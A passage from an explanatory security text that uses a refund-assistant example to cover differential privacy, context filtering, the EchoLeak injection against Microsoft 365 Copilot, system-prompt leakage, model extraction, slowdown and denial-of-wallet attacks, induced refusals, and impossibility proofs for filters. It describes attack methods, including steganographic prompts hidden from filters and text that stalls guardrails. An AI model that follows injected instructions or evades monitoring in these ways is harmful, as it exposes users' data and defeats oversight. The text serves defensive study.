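Now suppose an attacker examines the trained model in any way he likes and then answers whether Bob's record was in the data. Let $B$ be the set of models for which he would answer yes. His true-positive rate, the probability that he answers yes when the record was there, is $\Pr[T(X)\in B]$. His false-positive rate, the probability that he answers yes when it was not, is $\Pr[T(X')\in B]$. The definition therefore gives

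$$\text{true-positive rate}\le e^{\varepsilon}\times\text{false-positive rate}+\delta.$$

Suppose an attacker accepts a false-positive rate of 1 percent and $\delta$ is negligible. If $\varepsilon$ is 2, then $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 7.4, so the attacker detects Bob's record with a probability of at most 7.4 percent. If $\varepsilon$ is 8, then $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 2,981 and the bound is far above 100 percent. Exchanging $X$ and $X'$ gives a second bound, but it is 99.97 percent. A developer who advertises differential privacy with an $\varepsilon$ of 8 therefore guarantees practically no protection against this attack.

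The same reasoning applies to extraction. If Bob's email contains a random six-digit code, an attacker has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it from a model trained without the email. Training on the email can raise that chance to at most 7.4 in a million with an $\varepsilon$ of 2, or about 3,000 in a million with an $\varepsilon$ of 8. So even a large $\varepsilon$ gives some protection to secrets that are very hard to guess.

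An $\varepsilon$ of 2 still permits a considerable leak if the attacker already suspects that Bob's record was in the data. Ignoring $\delta$ again, examining the model can multiply the attacker's odds by up to 7.4, so an attacker who starts with even odds could become 88 percent confident.

Unlike a measured success rate, the bound covers every attacker, including one who has the weights, unlimited computing power and all the other training records. Fine-tuning the model doesn't help the attacker, because the definition already covers anything that can be computed from it. As in cryptography, the probabilities come from the defender's random choices. The guarantee assumes that the training program is correct and that its random numbers are unpredictable.

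### VaultGemma and the cost in quality

The usual method changes each step of training. The program takes a random batch of records and calculates a gradient for each one, here meaning the change to the weights that would best fit that record. It shrinks any gradient that exceeds a fixed length, sums the gradients, and adds random noise before changing the weights. The length limit restricts how much one record can affect the weights in that step, and the noise obscures the remaining effect. A separate calculation adds up the privacy loss over all the steps.

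Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) at Google used this method to train *VaultGemma*, a language model with 1 billion parameters, from scratch. Training took 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 text sequences in each batch. Its privacy guarantee has an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2 and a $\delta$ of at most $1.1\times10^{-10}$. The researchers tested about a million training passages by giving the model 50 tokens of each and comparing its continuation with the next 50. They detected no memorisation, although every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had shown some.

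The loss in quality was large. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.2 percent, while Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, scored 39.8 percent. On a set of easy science questions, VaultGemma scored 51.8 percent and Gemma 3 1B scored 71.3 percent. Sinha and colleagues say their model is about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

Private training also affects how accurate a model's claims are. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, some about AI products that didn't exist when the model was first trained. They then had the model write articles on these topics and checked each claim against the originals.

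| Fine-tuning | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|
| None | 32.9% |
| Without differential privacy | 37.7% |
| With an $\varepsilon$ of 16 | 33.8% |
| With an $\varepsilon$ of 8 | 31.6% |

At an $\varepsilon$ of 8, the model had apparently learned nothing useful about these products, although its score on science articles rose slightly. A private model learned a fact only if it recurred several times in the training data. Differential privacy should have roughly this effect on facts from a single record, but the models made false claims in place of the facts they hadn't learned. A shop that trains privately should therefore use old emails to teach the model tone and routine, and supply product facts in the context.

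### What differential privacy leaves out

VaultGemma's guarantee protects individual sequences of 1,024 tokens. Sinha and colleagues split long documents across several sequences, and a document could enter the data up to seven times, though most entered fewer than three. The guarantee counts each copy of a repeated sequence as a separate unit. If a secret appears in $k$ units, the bound for the whole secret uses $k\varepsilon$ instead of $\varepsilon$. With two copies, an attacker with a false-positive rate of 1 percent may detect the secret up to 55 percent of the time, and with three copies, the bound exceeds 100 percent.

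If the shop protects each email separately, a customer who wrote thirty times about the same illness gets very little protection. The shop should instead protect all of a customer's emails together, by limiting the combined gradient of every email to and from that person. This requires more noise for the same $\varepsilon$. Even then, a secret can appear in many customers' correspondence. If a member of staff put her private telephone number into hundreds of replies, the model may learn it just as it learns the shop's opening hours.

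Differential privacy also permits conclusions about a person that don't depend on their own record. *Security and Privacy* mentions models that predict a customer's pregnancy from her purchases, sometimes before she knows about it. Such a model would make the same prediction if she had never been in the training data, so removing her record would not protect her.

Finally, the guarantee covers only the stage of training that used the method. Private fine-tuning does not protect text that the purchased model had already memorised. For C1 this may be acceptable, because the shop's customers appear mainly in the shop's own emails. But no guarantee about training protects the order record that the model reads when it is in use.

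### Filtering what enters the context

A model can disclose anything in its context. Developers can train it to keep Bob's record from Alice, but as with prompt injection, training only makes disclosure less likely. Checking the finished reply for Bob's address isn't enough either, because the model might signal what he ordered through its choice of greeting, such as "Good morning" instead of "Hello". The shop should therefore enforce C1 before the model reads anything.

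If the lookup program never puts Bob's record into the context of a reply to Alice, his record does not affect the probability of any reply she might receive. The filter therefore achieves noninterference for any model, even one that an attacker controls completely. This holds only if the model keeps no memory from one customer to the next and Bob's record has not reached it by another route, such as the training data.

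To apply the filter, the mail program first establishes who sent the email, for example by sending a login link to the address stored with the order. It attaches the customer's identity to the session, where the model cannot change it. When the model requests an order record, the lookup program compares the order's owner with that identity and returns the record only if they match. The model must not supply the identity, since an email could cause it to supply Bob's. The lookup program should also give the same answer for another customer's order as for one that doesn't exist, so that an attacker cannot find out which order numbers are real.

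Many assistants search a large collection of documents for passages similar to a question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The search program should remove documents the user is not allowed to read before it looks for similar passages. If it removes them afterwards, a forbidden document may take the place of a permitted one, and the gap in the results can reveal that the forbidden document exists.

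Confidential text can also leak through the service that runs the model. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 120 studies of models that companies offer as a service. Some attacks infer another customer's prompt from small differences in response time, which arise when the service stores and reuses text it has already processed. The provider can usually read every prompt too. Cryptography and special hardware can prevent this, but Zhou and colleagues found no such protection that a customer could adopt without the provider's cooperation. The shop must therefore either trust its provider with the order records or run the model on its own computers.

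### EchoLeak

Filtering by the user's permissions is not enough if the context also contains text from an outsider. In June 2025, security researchers at Aim Labs disclosed a vulnerability they called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an employee's emails and files.

The attacker only had to send the employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, Copilot could retrieve that email together with confidential company documents. Copilot then followed the instructions and put confidential information into the web address of an image. The employee's browser requested the image automatically, which sent the information out of the company without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the fault on its own servers and reported that no customers were affected.

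Copilot had read only documents the employee was allowed to read, so a filter based on the employee's permissions would have let all of them through. The leak happened because the output could also reach the attacker. A retrieval filter should therefore admit only documents that every possible recipient of the output is allowed to see. If that makes an assistant useless, its designers have to restrict where the output can go, for instance with labels that follow confidential data through the system.

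The refund assistant has a simpler task, because each reply goes to one customer and needs only that customer's records. But if staff ask it to compare several customers' complaints, the model's context will contain all of those customers' records, along with emails that any of them may have manipulated. The shop should display the comparison as plain text, without images or links, and give the model no tool that can send anything during the task.

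### Why a system prompt cannot keep a secret

Developers usually put their instructions into a system prompt, which the program places at the start of every context. Users don't normally see this prompt, but the model has to read it to follow it and can therefore repeat it, including any password or discount code a developer has stored there. A program that blocks replies containing the exact text won't catch a translation or a version with hyphens between the letters. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend treating prompts as "potentially recoverable configuration, not secure storage".

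The password for the payment service belongs in the program that calls the service, because that program can use the password without showing it to the model. The refund rules can stay in the prompt, but the shop should assume that customers will learn them. Even a customer who never sees the prompt can work out the rules by sending complaints with slightly different details and comparing the decisions.

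A system prompt cannot control access either. Suppose the shop lets the assistant look up any order and adds "Disclose an order only to the customer who placed it" to the prompt. Like the refund rules, this sentence influences the model's output but does not enforce the restriction. It may prevent many careless disclosures, but the check in the lookup program has to work without it.

The image-sharing site wanted to stop users from learning the exact prompt of its filter. It can make the prompt harder to learn, and an attacker who doesn't know it will probably need more attempts to evade the filter. But the site can't guarantee secrecy, so it should test the filter against attackers who have read the prompt.

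### Copying a model through its answers

The shop can use ordinary permissions and encryption to protect the file that contains its photograph classifier. The classifier's answers are harder to protect, because every answer reveals something about the model. In model extraction, an attacker collects enough answers to build a copy of the model.

Suppose the classifier's score is a weighted sum of the $n$ values in a photograph:

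$$s(x)=w_1x_1+\dots+w_nx_n+b.$$

A linear model returns $b$ for a black image, in which every value is 0. It returns $w_1+b$ for an image in which only the first value is 1, and so on for the other values. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, an attacker can learn the whole model from 3,073 queries. An attacker cannot solve for a neural network's parameters this simply, but can send the network many photographs and train another model on its answers.

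An attacker can copy a language model's behaviour by training another model on its replies, and may also recover part of its weights. A typical language model calculates its scores for every token in the vocabulary from a much shorter list of internal numbers, using a fixed table of weights. If the service returns all the scores, the attacker can use linear algebra to work out the length of that list and recover the table up to a change of coordinates. Providers can prevent this calculation by returning only text, but they can't withhold the text, since that is what they sell.

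Rate limits restrict how many answers each account receives in a given time. If the shop returned exact scores but allowed only ten photographs per account each month, an attacker with one account would need almost 26 years to send 3,073 queries, but an attacker with 308 accounts could finish in a month. The limit works better if each query costs money. For example, the shop could accept only one photograph per purchased item. If the cheapest item costs 5 euros, 3,073 queries would cost more than 15,000 euros, although the attacker would get some of this back in refunds.

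If the shop returns only "damaged" or "undamaged", an attacker needs even more answers to copy the classifier, because each answer supplies at most one bit of information. To learn 3,073 numbers to a precision of ten bits each, he needs at least 30,730 answers. However, a less precise copy may be good enough for practising evasion before he submits a real photograph. The shop should therefore assume that the attacker already has a copy of the classifier when it tests requirement I1.

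## Availability when inputs control the cost of an answer

Rate limits make the shop's classifier harder to copy and also help keep the shop's service running. Under requirement A1, the shop must answer 95 percent of emails within ten minutes, even when one sender floods it. Floods threaten every public service, but a language model makes them worse because one short email can take far more computing than another of the same length.

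### Two meanings of availability

A service can fail by answering too late or by giving unusable answers, like a filter that flags images at random. In *Security and Privacy*, Kästner also gives the examples of filters that flag almost everything or almost nothing.

Average accuracy can hide this second kind of failure. Suppose 1 percent of a million images are violent. A filter that flags nothing classifies 99 percent of them correctly, while one that flags everything catches all 10,000 violent images but also blocks 990,000 harmless ones. The image-sharing site therefore needs separate bounds on the share of violent images the filter misses and the share of harmless images it blocks.

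A1 covers only time. The shop could satisfy it by sending every customer the same one-line acknowledgement within a minute.

### Why the cost of an answer varies

Each token of output requires another run of the language model, so longer answers take more computation. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called reasoning tokens, before they answer. Users usually don't see these tokens, but the provider charges for them, so two identical answers can differ greatly in cost.

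Tools add to the cost of an agent, because the model reads the whole context again after every tool call. If the first prompt has $P$ tokens and each result adds $T$, then over $N$ calls to the model it reads

$$N P+\frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,T$$

tokens in total, as Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, calculate. With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and results of 500, five calls read 10,000 tokens and forty calls read 430,000. Eight times as many calls thus require 43 times as much reading.

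Even an image classifier, which performs the same calculation for every image, can use more energy and time on some images than on others. Many values inside the network are zero for an ordinary image, and efficient hardware skips them. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) explains that an attacker can craft an image that makes more of these values non-zero, so the hardware skips fewer of them and uses more energy and time.

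In 2020, Shumailov and others introduced such inputs as sponge examples. According to *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026), they raised the energy use and response time of language-processing models about thirtyfold with white-box access. A single input also raised the response time of a commercial translation service from about a millisecond to several seconds. *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning* (Cinà, Demontis and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker who controls a small part of the training can make a model slow on every input.

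### Slowdown attacks on reasoning models and agents

More recent attacks use ordinary text. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) placed an irrelevant problem in a document that the model would read, such as an encyclopaedia article. The model worked through the problem in its hidden reasoning and then answered the user's question, usually about as accurately as before.

On one set of questions, OpenAI's model o1 wrote an average of 7,150 reasoning tokens instead of its usual 570, or 13 times as many. On another set, it wrote 7,440 instead of 160, or 46 times as many. The second factor is larger mainly because the usual reasoning was shorter. For planning a service's capacity, the number of added tokens is more useful than the factor, and it was about 7,000 in both cases.

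Newer models still have this weakness. A 2026 revision of the paper compares several generations of models under the same attack. GPT-5 wrote about 3,600 reasoning tokens and the older o3-mini about 2,200, while Claude Fable 5 wrote 3,900 and Claude 3.7 wrote 1,700. Kumar and colleagues conclude that newer models are more vulnerable, although o1, which is older than o3-mini, wrote more than any of them. The researchers also tried three guardrail products, and none flagged any of the attacks.

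An attacker who controls a tool can make an agent write more tokens than the limit on a single run allows. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, changed only the text of a tool's descriptions and messages, so that an agent made a series of long, unnecessary calls before it received the result it needed. The agent usually still completed its task. Each run of the model was limited to 16,384 tokens, but the agents wrote more than 60,000 tokens per request, because a limit of $M$ tokens per run allows up to $nM$ tokens over $n$ runs.

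A tool can lead an agent to make many calls even without misleading it. In an example from *OverServe* (2026), an agent made 42 calls, 38 of them to check the status of updates. The status tool's description was accurate and included the fact that updates advance in the background whether or not anyone calls the tool.

Attackers can also slow down a defence. Some agents have a guardrail, a second language model that reviews each action before the program carries it out. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted text resembling a safety analysis into material the guardrail would read, which made the guardrail write a far longer analysis than usual. The slowest check took more than twelve minutes. When several agents shared a guardrail, an attack on one made the others wait 113 to 146 seconds.

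| Source | What the attacker controls | What the researchers measured | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and others | The input | Energy and response time | About 30 times |
| Kumar and colleagues | A document the model reads | Reasoning tokens per question | 46 times |
| Zhou, Wang and colleagues | Text the guardrail reads | Time for one check | 148 times |
| Zhou, Zheng and colleagues | A tool | Output tokens per request | 658 times |
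| Zhang, Xia and colleagues | A tool | Input tokens in a whole session, relative to the first call | 14,293 times |

The last factor is hard to interpret because those sessions started from a request of only 2 to 10 tokens, so even a moderately long session would produce a large ratio. The most expensive attacked session cost $3.40, and the most expensive ordinary one cost $0.025. An attack meant to run up the victim's bill is called denial of wallet. A shop with no spending limit has to pay the bill, while a shop with a limit may use up its budget and stop answering customers.

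### Refusals caused by an attacker

An attacker can also make a service useless without slowing it down. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) searched for short strings that make a safety filter reject harmless requests. With access to the parameters of Llama Guard 3, a publicly available filter, they found strings of about 30 characters that made it reject over 97 percent of requests.

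The attack works only if the string is in the victim's own requests, so the attacker might have to alter a template in the victim's software. It was also much less effective against GPT-4o, whose parameters are secret and which refused at most 15.5 percent of requests. The two existing defences that the researchers tested on the public filters reduced the attack's success, but the filters then caught less than 30 percent of unsafe requests.

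Systems that search a collection of documents are easier to attack. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) shows that a single "blocker" document in the collection can make a system refuse to answer a particular question. The filter that enforces C1 gives the refund assistant some protection. It keeps a stranger's email out of the context of a reply to Alice, so the email cannot make the model refuse her. The shop would lose this protection if it let the assistant search old complaints for similar cases.

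### Limits that hold whatever the model does

Suppose a normal reply from the refund assistant takes 500 tokens, including any reasoning. An email that leads to a 20,000-token reply uses the capacity of 40 normal replies. If the program stops the model after 2,000 tokens, the same email uses the capacity of only 4. The program can enforce this limit whatever the email contains, because the model produces another token only if the program runs it again.

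The token cap has to cover all the work on one email. If it applied to each run separately, an email that caused ten runs could still use 20,000 tokens. The program should also limit the email's length, the number of tool calls and the total time, since a slow tool can delay a reply without producing any tokens.

A cap on the tokens written for each email does not limit how many emails arrive. Suppose the shop's model can write 400,000 tokens an hour, and 400 honest customers use half of that. Without a cap, ten hostile emails that each make the model write 20,000 tokens would use up the other half. With a cap of 2,000 tokens per email, an attacker needs 100 emails, which are still easy to send. If the program also processes at most five emails an hour from each sender, a single sender can use no more than 10,000 tokens an hour, or 2.5 percent of the capacity.

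A1 assumes that the flood comes from one address, and the quota is enough for that. An attacker with twenty addresses could still use up all the spare capacity, or he could forge Bob's address and use up Bob's quota. To prevent this, the shop can give a quota to each customer who has confirmed his identity through a login link, and put all other emails in a separate queue with a fixed share of the capacity. Ordinary code can send the links, so they use none of the model's capacity.

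Separate queues also keep slow emails from delaying the others. If one copy of the model writes 50 tokens a second and handles emails in order, two emails that each take 20,000 tokens to answer delay every email behind them by more than 13 minutes. With the cap, the delay is 80 seconds.

Some emails from honest customers will also reach the limits, so the shop needs a simpler fallback. For example, ordinary code could send the order's delivery status and pass the email to staff. Tighter limits mean that more customers receive only the fallback.

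Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested spending limits on 24 legitimate tasks that required many steps. With a fixed limit of $0.10 per task, an agent completed 13. The agent completed 22 when the program released more money each time it verified progress.

The researchers also combined four limits, on context size, context growth, number of calls and total spending. The combination stopped all 41 recorded attacks of the recurring kind under each of three settings. Recorded attacks cannot adapt, so the researchers constructed seven more sequences, most of them designed to avoid particular limits. The most expensive reached $0.105 before the program stopped it, slightly over the $0.10 limit, because the program checks the total only between calls. Such safeguards still seem rare. The researchers found signs of any of the four in only 71 of 3,830 public repositories of software that connects agents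 to tools.

### Failing open or closed

If a check has a time limit, the program needs a rule for what to do when time runs out. The check fails open if the program allows the action without a verdict, and fails closed if the program blocks it.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues tested both rules in a simulated shop, where an agent attempted ten shopping tasks and the guardrail had 30 seconds to review each action. Without an attack, the agent completed five tasks. Under attack, the guardrail that failed closed blocked 34 of 55 actions, and the agent completed three tasks. When the guardrail failed open, the agent completed six tasks, but in one of them it submitted a payment that the guardrail had not reviewed. Ten tasks are too few to draw conclusions from the difference between five and six. The unreviewed payment is more important because the guardrail is meant to prevent such payments.

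Failing open therefore sacrifices integrity, and failing closed sacrifices availability. If checks failed only by accident, a designer could choose between the two partly by how often they fail. But an attacker who can slow a check down can choose when it fails, so a check that fails open gives no protection against him.

The requirements must state which comes first. For payments, the shop should put I1 before A1, because a delayed refund can go out the next day, while the shop may never recover a wrong payment. It could add a rule that if the refund check gives no verdict within five seconds, no refund goes out and the reply tells the customer that staff will decide. Replies then continue while payments wait, so A1 can still hold. Other systems need the opposite order. A model that screens calls to an emergency number for pranks should let every call through when it fails, because blocking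 a real emergency call is worse than answering a prank.

The design of the check also affects how often this conflict arises. The check for I1 uses ordinary code to compare amounts and card numbers, which takes about the same time for every request. An email therefore cannot slow it down the way it could slow a guardrail that reads and reasons about text. The check will still fail if the order database is down.

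### The quality of the answers that arrive

Limits on tokens, calls and time cannot guarantee that an answer is good. Ordinary code can verify that a reply went out within ten minutes, but not that it answered the customer's question. For example, poisoned training data could make every reply worse without changing its length or speed.

The shop can set a target for quality, such as that staff reject no more than 5 percent of drafts in any week. Staff already read every draft, so measuring this takes little extra work. But like any test score, the result cannot rule out a new attack that makes most of next week's drafts useless.

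Code can detect some crude failures. If the assistant normally refuses 2 percent of requests and one morning refuses 60 percent, a program that counts refusals can alert staff and switch to an earlier version of the model. The program should count affected customers rather than emails, or one attacker could trigger the switch by sending hundreds of requests that deserve a refusal. An attack that spoils one more reply in a hundred would probably not trigger an alarm, so the shop would have to rely on the staff who read the drafts to notice it.

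## What the impossibility proofs establish

Experiments can show that a defence failed, but not that every better version would fail too. Some researchers have therefore tried to prove mathematically that whole classes of defences must fail, and five of their results are relevant to systems like the refund assistant. What such a theorem means in practice depends on whether it covers every model or only one constructed for the proof. It also depends on how failure is defined, because an imperfect defence can still give an attacker nothing useful.

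### Filters that run faster than the model

Suppose the shop uses a small program that needs little compute to block malicious emails before they reach its language model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that no general method can produce reliable filters of this kind. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference.

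In their setting, the filter's developers can send the model any prompts but cannot look inside it. The finished filter must run much faster than the model. It must also let through most prompts from a varied source of harmless ones, since otherwise it could block everything.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a problem that somebody can create quickly but that takes others a fixed, long time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. In the version that Ball and colleagues use, the creator multiplies two large primes to get $n$ and picks a number $r$. The solution is

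$$r^{(2^t)} \bmod n,$$

the remainder after dividing $r^{(2^t)}$ by $n$. Anyone who knows only $n$, $r$ and $t$ has to square $r$ again and again, $t$ times in a row. The creator knows the primes and can take a shortcut. For example, let $n$ be 77, $r$ be 2 and $t$ be 10. A solver squares ten times, keeping only remainders, and arrives at 16. The creator knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so he divides $2^{10}=1024$ by 6 × 10, gets a remainder of 4, and calculates $2^4=16$ at once.

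The attacker uses the puzzle's solution as a key to encrypt a harmful prompt, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted prompt in an innocent-looking email. He has the email written by a language model, which chooses words at random as it writes, for instance between "late" and "delayed". If both words are equally likely, one random bit determines the choice, and the attacker replaces that bit with a bit of his hidden message. (The proof also covers words that are not equally likely.) Because the hidden bits look random, the email looks like any other from the same source.

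The target model works out which bits produced the email, solves the puzzle, decrypts the prompt and follows it. A filter that doesn't run long enough to solve the puzzle cannot tell this email from a harmless one.

Ball and colleagues constructed a model that does all this and acknowledge that its behaviour is "contrived". Nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for searching a complaint's word choices for time-lock puzzles, so the theorem does not imply that anyone can get past a filter in front of the shop's model. An attacker could explain the decoding procedure in his email, but then the filter could read the explanation too.

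The theorem rules out a method that takes any untrusted model, sends it queries and returns a fast filter that reliably blocks harmful prompts. The shop should not believe a supplier who promises such a filter for every model. A guarantee for one model would have to use some knowledge of how that model works. Ball and colleagues defend their artificial example by citing a 2016 theft of over 60 million dollars through contracts on the Ethereum network, in which the thief used a flaw that had seemed equally artificial. This precedent is a good reason to take the theorem seriously, but it is not evidence that deployed models behave like the constructed one.

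A second theorem concerns filters that read the model's output. For any model, Ball and colleagues construct another model and a definition of harm. The new model's outputs are harmful under that definition, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the original model's outputs, even if the filter runs for longer than the model. The definition is as artificial as the model, since a text counts as harmful if it contains a hidden puzzle with a harmful message. Output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, as Ball and colleagues note, and requirement I1 is such a case.

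Ball and colleagues conclude more broadly that filters outside a model cannot make it safe. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is broader still. The theorems don't fully support either claim, because they leave out filters that use the model's internals, and the main theorem also leaves out prompt filters as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues answer that anyone with such a powerful filter could use it in place of the untrusted model. This is a reasonable argument about cost, but it isn't part of the proof, and a company might still pay for both if the untrusted model wrote better replies.

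### Filters that judge meaning

The definition of harm is also central to *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023), which examines filters that decide whether the meaning of a text is permissible. Its first argument uses Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs. The theorem implies that no checker can decide, for every program, whether it has a given behaviour, unless all programs have that behaviour or none do.

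No filter can tell, for every program a language model might write, whether the program will ever delete a file. If one could, we could take any calculation, add a command that deletes a file once the calculation ends, and use the filter to find out whether the calculation ever ends. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this for every calculation.

Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. A cautious filter can also avoid the problem by rejecting every program it cannot prove harmless, but it will then reject many harmless ones.

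Their second argument, which covers texts of limited length, assumes that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes and that the filter has no information about which codes the user can decode. If a text is forbidden, an encoded version must be forbidden too, because the user can recover the original. For any permitted text and any forbidden one, some code turns the forbidden text into the permitted one, so the permitted text could be a forbidden message in disguise. A filter that must never let a forbidden message through therefore has to block it. The same is true of every other permitted text, so the filter must permit either everything or nothing.

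The greeting that tells Alice whether Bob has ordered medicine is a disguised message of this kind. Glukhov and colleagues point out that two permitted replies are enough to extract any text, one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a 40-character address would take 320 emails.

Attackers can also split a forbidden task into permitted parts. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks in separate conversations for an email that invites the recipient to download an attachment, a function that records keystrokes, and a function that sends a file to a remote server. He then combines the results into spyware. This only works if he already knows how the parts fit together.

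The proof about codes does not cover filters that read the user's request together with the output. Such a filter might notice Alice asking for a greeting that depends on Bob's order. Glukhov and colleagues reply that requests can contain programs, so the limit from Rice's theorem applies again. The proof also counts every possible disguise as a violation, so it rules out a guarantee but does not show how often a disguise would succeed. Real models make mistakes when they apply complicated codes, though fewer if they can run programs. A code also cannot extract Bob's record from a model that never received it.

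*Position* (Glukhov et al., 2024), a later version published as a position paper at the peer-reviewed conference ICML, proposes judging a text by its form instead of its meaning. The strictest version permits only texts from a list approved in advance. If the shop limited its assistant to 20 standard replies, no reply could contain an address. An attacker who controlled the choice of reply could still extract about 4.3 bits from each one, but would need at least 75 emails to obtain the same 40 characters.

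### Rewriting prompts continuously

Instead of blocking a suspicious prompt, a defence can rewrite it before the model reads it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study a rewriter $D$ that turns each prompt $x$ into a prompt $D(x)$. A score $f(x)$ measures how far the model's response to $x$ departs from safe behaviour, and a prompt is safe if its score is below a threshold $\tau$. We would like the rewriter to have three properties:

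- Similar prompts receive similar rewrites, which means that $D$ is continuous.
- Safe prompts remain unchanged.
- Every rewritten prompt is safe.

Bhatt and colleagues prove that no rewriter can be continuous, leave safe prompts unchanged, and always output a safe prompt, meaning one that scores below the threshold. The proof assumes that the scoring function $f$ is continuous, that some prompts are safe and others score above the threshold, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning that it does not fall into separate pieces. For example, suppose the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, each prompt's score is the number itself, and the threshold is 0.5. The rewriter must leave every number below 0.5 unchanged. Because it is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, and a score of 0.5 is not below the threshold.

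The general proof follows the same idea:

1. If prompts that $D$ leaves unchanged get closer and closer to some prompt, $D$ leaves that prompt unchanged too, because it is continuous. The set of unchanged prompts is therefore closed, which means that it contains all its limits.
2. Every safe prompt is unchanged, so every limit of safe prompts is unchanged.
3. The set of safe prompts is open. Since $f$ is continuous, a small enough change to a safe prompt leaves it safe.
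4. In a connected space, only the empty set and the whole space are both open and closed. The safe prompts form neither, so their set is not closed, and some limit $z$ of safe prompts is not itself safe.
5. The score of $z$ cannot be above $\tau$, because $z$ is a limit of prompts that score below $\tau$. It cannot be below $\tau$ either, because $z$ is not safe. So $f(z)=\tau$, and $D$ leaves $z$ unchanged.

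This basic theorem guarantees a failure only at a prompt that scores exactly at the threshold. In the example, the rewriter $D(x)=\min(x,\,0.5)$ is continuous, leaves safe prompts alone and never returns a prompt that scores above 0.5. It fails only because the definition requires a score below 0.5 instead of at most 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is harmless in practice if the model's behaviour at the threshold is harmless.

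With further assumptions, they obtain more. If $f$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and $D$ increases distances by a factor of at most $K$, then

$$f(D(x))\ \ge\ \tau-LK\cdot \mathrm{dist}(x,z).$$

The rewriter cannot make prompts near $z$ much safer than the threshold. Another theorem shows that a region of prompts stays unsafe after rewriting. It applies only if the score rises steeply near $z$ and the rewriter moves prompts in directions where the score changes slowly.

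The experiments give little reason to expect this from a good rewriter. Bhatt and colleagues measured 82 kinds of prompt on GPT-3.5 Turbo and found 66 clearly unsafe. Their first defence made no changes to the prompts, so all 66 remained unsafe. They then built a rewriter that moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction that would have lowered the score fastest. The theorem predicted that three kinds of prompt would remain unsafe, and these three did, along with 65 others. Rewriters that could jump up to eight steps on the researchers' grid left no unsafe prompts, but they were not continuous, so the theorem did not apply to them.

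It is also doubtful whether real prompts form a connected space, since nobody can change a word by an arbitrarily small amount. Bhatt and colleagues reply that we can always extend a finite set of measured scores to a continuous function. But then the prompt $z$ may lie between real texts and correspond to nothing an attacker could type. For finite sets of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues prove that a rewriter with the second and third properties must turn two different prompts into the same one. This is hardly a weakness, because a defender wants the rewriter to turn an attack into something harmless.

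Bhatt and colleagues exclude blocklists, output filters, human review, classifiers that reject prompts, and changes to the model's training or architecture, so their theorem does not cover most defences in use. They checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, so errors in the reasoning are unlikely, but Lean cannot check whether the assumptions describe real prompts. The paper lists no journal or conference, so there is no sign of peer review.

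### Recovering where text came from

Prompt injection would be easier to prevent if the model could always tell the developers' words from a customer's. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) argue in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* that it cannot do so perfectly when both kinds of text share one representation. Their paper, too, lists no journal or conference.

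Let $z$ now be the list of numbers that represents a piece of text inside the model. Write $P(z)$ for its probability if the text comes from the developers and $Q(z)$ if it comes from outside. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_z |P(z)-Q(z)|.$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they are disjoint, which means that no representation can come from both sources. If both sources are equally likely, the best possible guess about the origin is wrong with probability

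$$P_e=\tfrac12\big(1-\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\big).$$

Suppose, for example, that there are only three possible representations:

| Representation | Probability for developers' text | Probability for outside text |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10% |
| B | 20% | 20% |
| C | 10% | 70% |

The total variation distance is half of (0.6 + 0 + 0.6), or 0.6, so the lowest possible error is 20 percent. The best strategy is to guess "developers" for A and "outside" for C, and toss a coin for B. Any overlap between the distributions makes the error greater than zero.

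For single tokens at the model's input, overlap is certain, because a token's embedding usually does not depend on who wrote it. Representations in later layers also depend on the token's position and neighbours, and there Pant and colleagues assume an overlap without proving it. To support the assumption, they measured the distance between system prompts and users' messages inside Llama 3.1 8B. This distance, called the maximum mean discrepancy, was 0.61 at the first layer, 0.91 at layer 8 and 0.76 at the last. However, it can also be small for distributions that lie close together without overlapping, so the results do not establish that the error is greater than zero.

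Even if the model's error is greater than zero, it may be as small as one in a trillion, which may leave an attacker nothing to exploit. A model may also mistake an email for the developers' text and still not request a refund, perhaps because the developers' rules forbid it. Conversely, a model that identified every email correctly might still follow the instructions in one. The formula limits how accurately a model can identify the origin of a text, while security depends on how the model acts on that identification.

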